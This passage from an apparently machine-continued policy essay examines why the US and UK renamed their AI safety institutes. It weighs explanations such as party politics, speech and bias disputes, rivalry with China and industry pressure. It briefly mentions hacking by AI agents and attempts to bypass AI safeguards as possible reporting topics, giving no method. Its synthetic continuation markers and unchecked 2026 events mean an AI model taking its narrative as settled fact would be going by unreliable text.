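Britain is the most useful comparison because its institute never had a three-part name and used "safety" to cover all its work. On 14 February 2025, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that "security" would replace "safety" in the name. The government kept the work on weapons and hacking, added a team on criminal misuse, and excluded bias. It made much the same choices as Lutnick did in June, without having used the American formula.

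Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. If he was right, the new name described the work more accurately than the old one. But AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, thought the government was turning towards the use of AI in defence. It also warned that the most advanced systems pose their own threats to national security, so even a critic of the change argued in terms of security.

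Britain may not be a separate case, since it is plausible that British officials were trying to please Washington. In Paris, three days before the change, Vice President JD Vance had criticised the focus on safety, and the American formula had been used internationally since at least 2023. Kyle called the change a "logical next step", and the timing alone doesn't prove otherwise. But if Britain did follow Vance, it was responding to American politics, not to the wording of Biden's documents.

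The British case also bears on another objection, that one label might have been even easier to discard than three. Opponents of a policy called "AI safety" can drop all of it at once, but under the formula they also have to deal with "secure" and "trustworthy". Kyle changed his institute's single label with a press release. A defender of the claim that the three-part wording made safety easier to drop would answer that the loss of a single label is more visible, because people would ask what had happened to the weapons tests. In Britain, ministers replied that the tests would continue under the new name.

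Five days before Lutnick announced the US institute's new name, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to keep "safety" in it. An early draft of the press release gave the centre largely the same responsibilities as before. Both details come from anonymous sources, and the draft may have changed for reasons nobody has explained. Still, they suggest that officials decided on the centre's responsibilities before its name.

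Officials can easily relabel almost anything. Trump's September 2026 order even replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Biden's drafters could hardly have chosen words that would prevent such relabeling.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Party politics explains why Trump cancelled Biden's AI order so quickly. He cancelled dozens of Biden's orders, on many subjects, on his first day. Party politics doesn't explain why his administration then kept some parts of the formula and dropped others, because officials who only wanted to erase Biden's work would have closed the AI Safety Institute. It also doesn't explain why Britain's Labour government made a similar choice about what to keep.

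**Disputes over speech and bias** explain more. Trump's promise in Iowa linked the order to censorship, and the Republican platform linked its repeal to free speech. *Inside the Fight to Align and Control Modern AI Systems* (Carvao, August 2025) connected the argument over "woke AI" to provisions in Trump's AI action plan that would bring ideology into the rules for government purchases. On this view, officials dropped the work on bias because they disagreed with it, and would have dropped it under any heading.

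Vance's Paris speech linked AI safety to the control of speech. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, which he recalled as the title of an earlier conference. One of his four main points was that AI must remain free from ideological bias. He later accepted that the internet should be a safe place, but objected to preventing an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation, which he distinguished from stopping a predator who targets a child.

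The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* quotes Vance's best-known line, that the AI future won't be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In the same speech he promised to block hostile foreign powers that steal AI or turn it into a weapon, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. He therefore treated safety as suspect and security as respectable. But he took the word "safety" from the name of an international conference, not from Biden's formula.

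Technology companies may also have contributed to the association. They have long called the staff who moderate users' posts "trust and safety" teams, and the July 2023 promises use that phrase. "Security" had no such link to deleting posts. If this made "safety" easier to attack, the choice of words did matter, but the damage came from the link between safety and content moderation, not from listing safety next to security.

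**Competition with China** fits the parts of the new policy that deal with other countries, such as the centre's evaluations of foreign models. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, by the lawyers Ghavi and Katsuki (July 2025), describes keeping an edge over China as the plan's strategic focus. Competition is a weaker explanation for dropping safety, because Democrats also wanted to win. GZERO Media quotes Kamala Harris telling her party's 2024 convention that America, "not China", must win the competition for the century, while her platform called for more regulation.

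The sudden success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 can't explain the repeal either, because Trump had promised the repeal more than a year earlier. Brookings accepted that DeepSeek's success might justify reviewing American policy, but concluded that the AI Safety Institute should become a permanent part of that policy. Rivalry with China was even a reason to keep some measures that lapsed, such as the proposed rules on foreign customers of American cloud firms. Officials still had the legal basis for those rules, because Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the cyber emergency behind them remained in effect.

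**Pressure from industry** is the explanation that Carvão and his colleagues favour. They note that in March 2025 OpenAI asked the government to "reimagine" the institute as a single "front door" for AI companies. A Tech Policy Press article on the new centre called the change unsurprising and mentioned the technology executives who sat at the front of Trump's inauguration. But industry wasn't united. When Carvão and his colleagues analysed 10,068 public comments on the action plan, they classed fewer than half (41%) of the largest technology companies' submissions as supporting acceleration. OpenAI was also partly asking for something it already had, because the institute had been the companies' main contact in government since October 2024.

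**The officials' own reasons** were about regulation in general. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) complained of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" and "onerous" government control, but the accompanying order didn't name the policies that were holding companies back (Fortune, 2025). Politicians don't always give their real motives, but these reasons fit what happened quite well, since the compulsory reports ended and the testing that came back is voluntary.

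Dislike of compulsory duties and distrust of anything connected with speech or bias explain nearly every change without reference to the three-part wording. The first explains the changes to reports on computing power and weights, and the second explains the changes on bias. Distrust of speech-related measures may also explain the change on watermarking, if officials associated marks on fake content with policing misinformation, though that is a guess.

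### Did the wording shape what officials rebuilt?

The wording may still have influenced what Trump's officials rebuilt after January 2025, even if it had no effect on what he revoked that month. They needed a reason for each piece of work, and Biden's documents had already justified some of it by calling biological and cyber risks matters of national security. The institute's supporters could repeat that justification to a Republican administration almost word for word, while supporters of the work on bias had no comparable argument.

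This is a reasonable account of 2025. Without new legislation, the U.S. Department of Commerce could direct the centre to work on risks that Biden's officials had already linked to national security. Officials probably found it easier to continue the programme because the old documents could be read as supporting it.

The account is weaker for 2026, because events offer a simpler explanation. Trump's June order concentrates on hacking, which had by then become the most visible danger. Cameron reports that an earlier draft order, which Trump backed away from, was partly inspired by the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly. If the model that caused alarm that spring had been unusually good at designing pathogens, the order would probably have had a different emphasis, whatever Biden had written in 2023.

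Safety language also returned that year, in the September accord. The defender might say that this was only a voluntary pledge, which required nothing of the government. The Super Intelligence Force is a better test because it advises on what the government itself should do. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites media reports on its charter, according to which it will consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its report should also cover civil liberties.

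These are only topics for a report, and the group must also consider the costs of excessive regulation. But they show that the administration can still take up a subject it dropped in 2025. If the group recommends a reporting duty and Trump accepts it, part of what he revoked would return after a series of break-ins by AI agents, perhaps under a different name.

The 2023 testing promise described biological and cyber risks as national security concerns. This was probably the part of the wording that helped, because it gave later officials a reason they could accept for continuing the tests. It would have given them the same reason under a single heading called "safe AI", so its usefulness doesn't depend on listing safety, security and trust separately.
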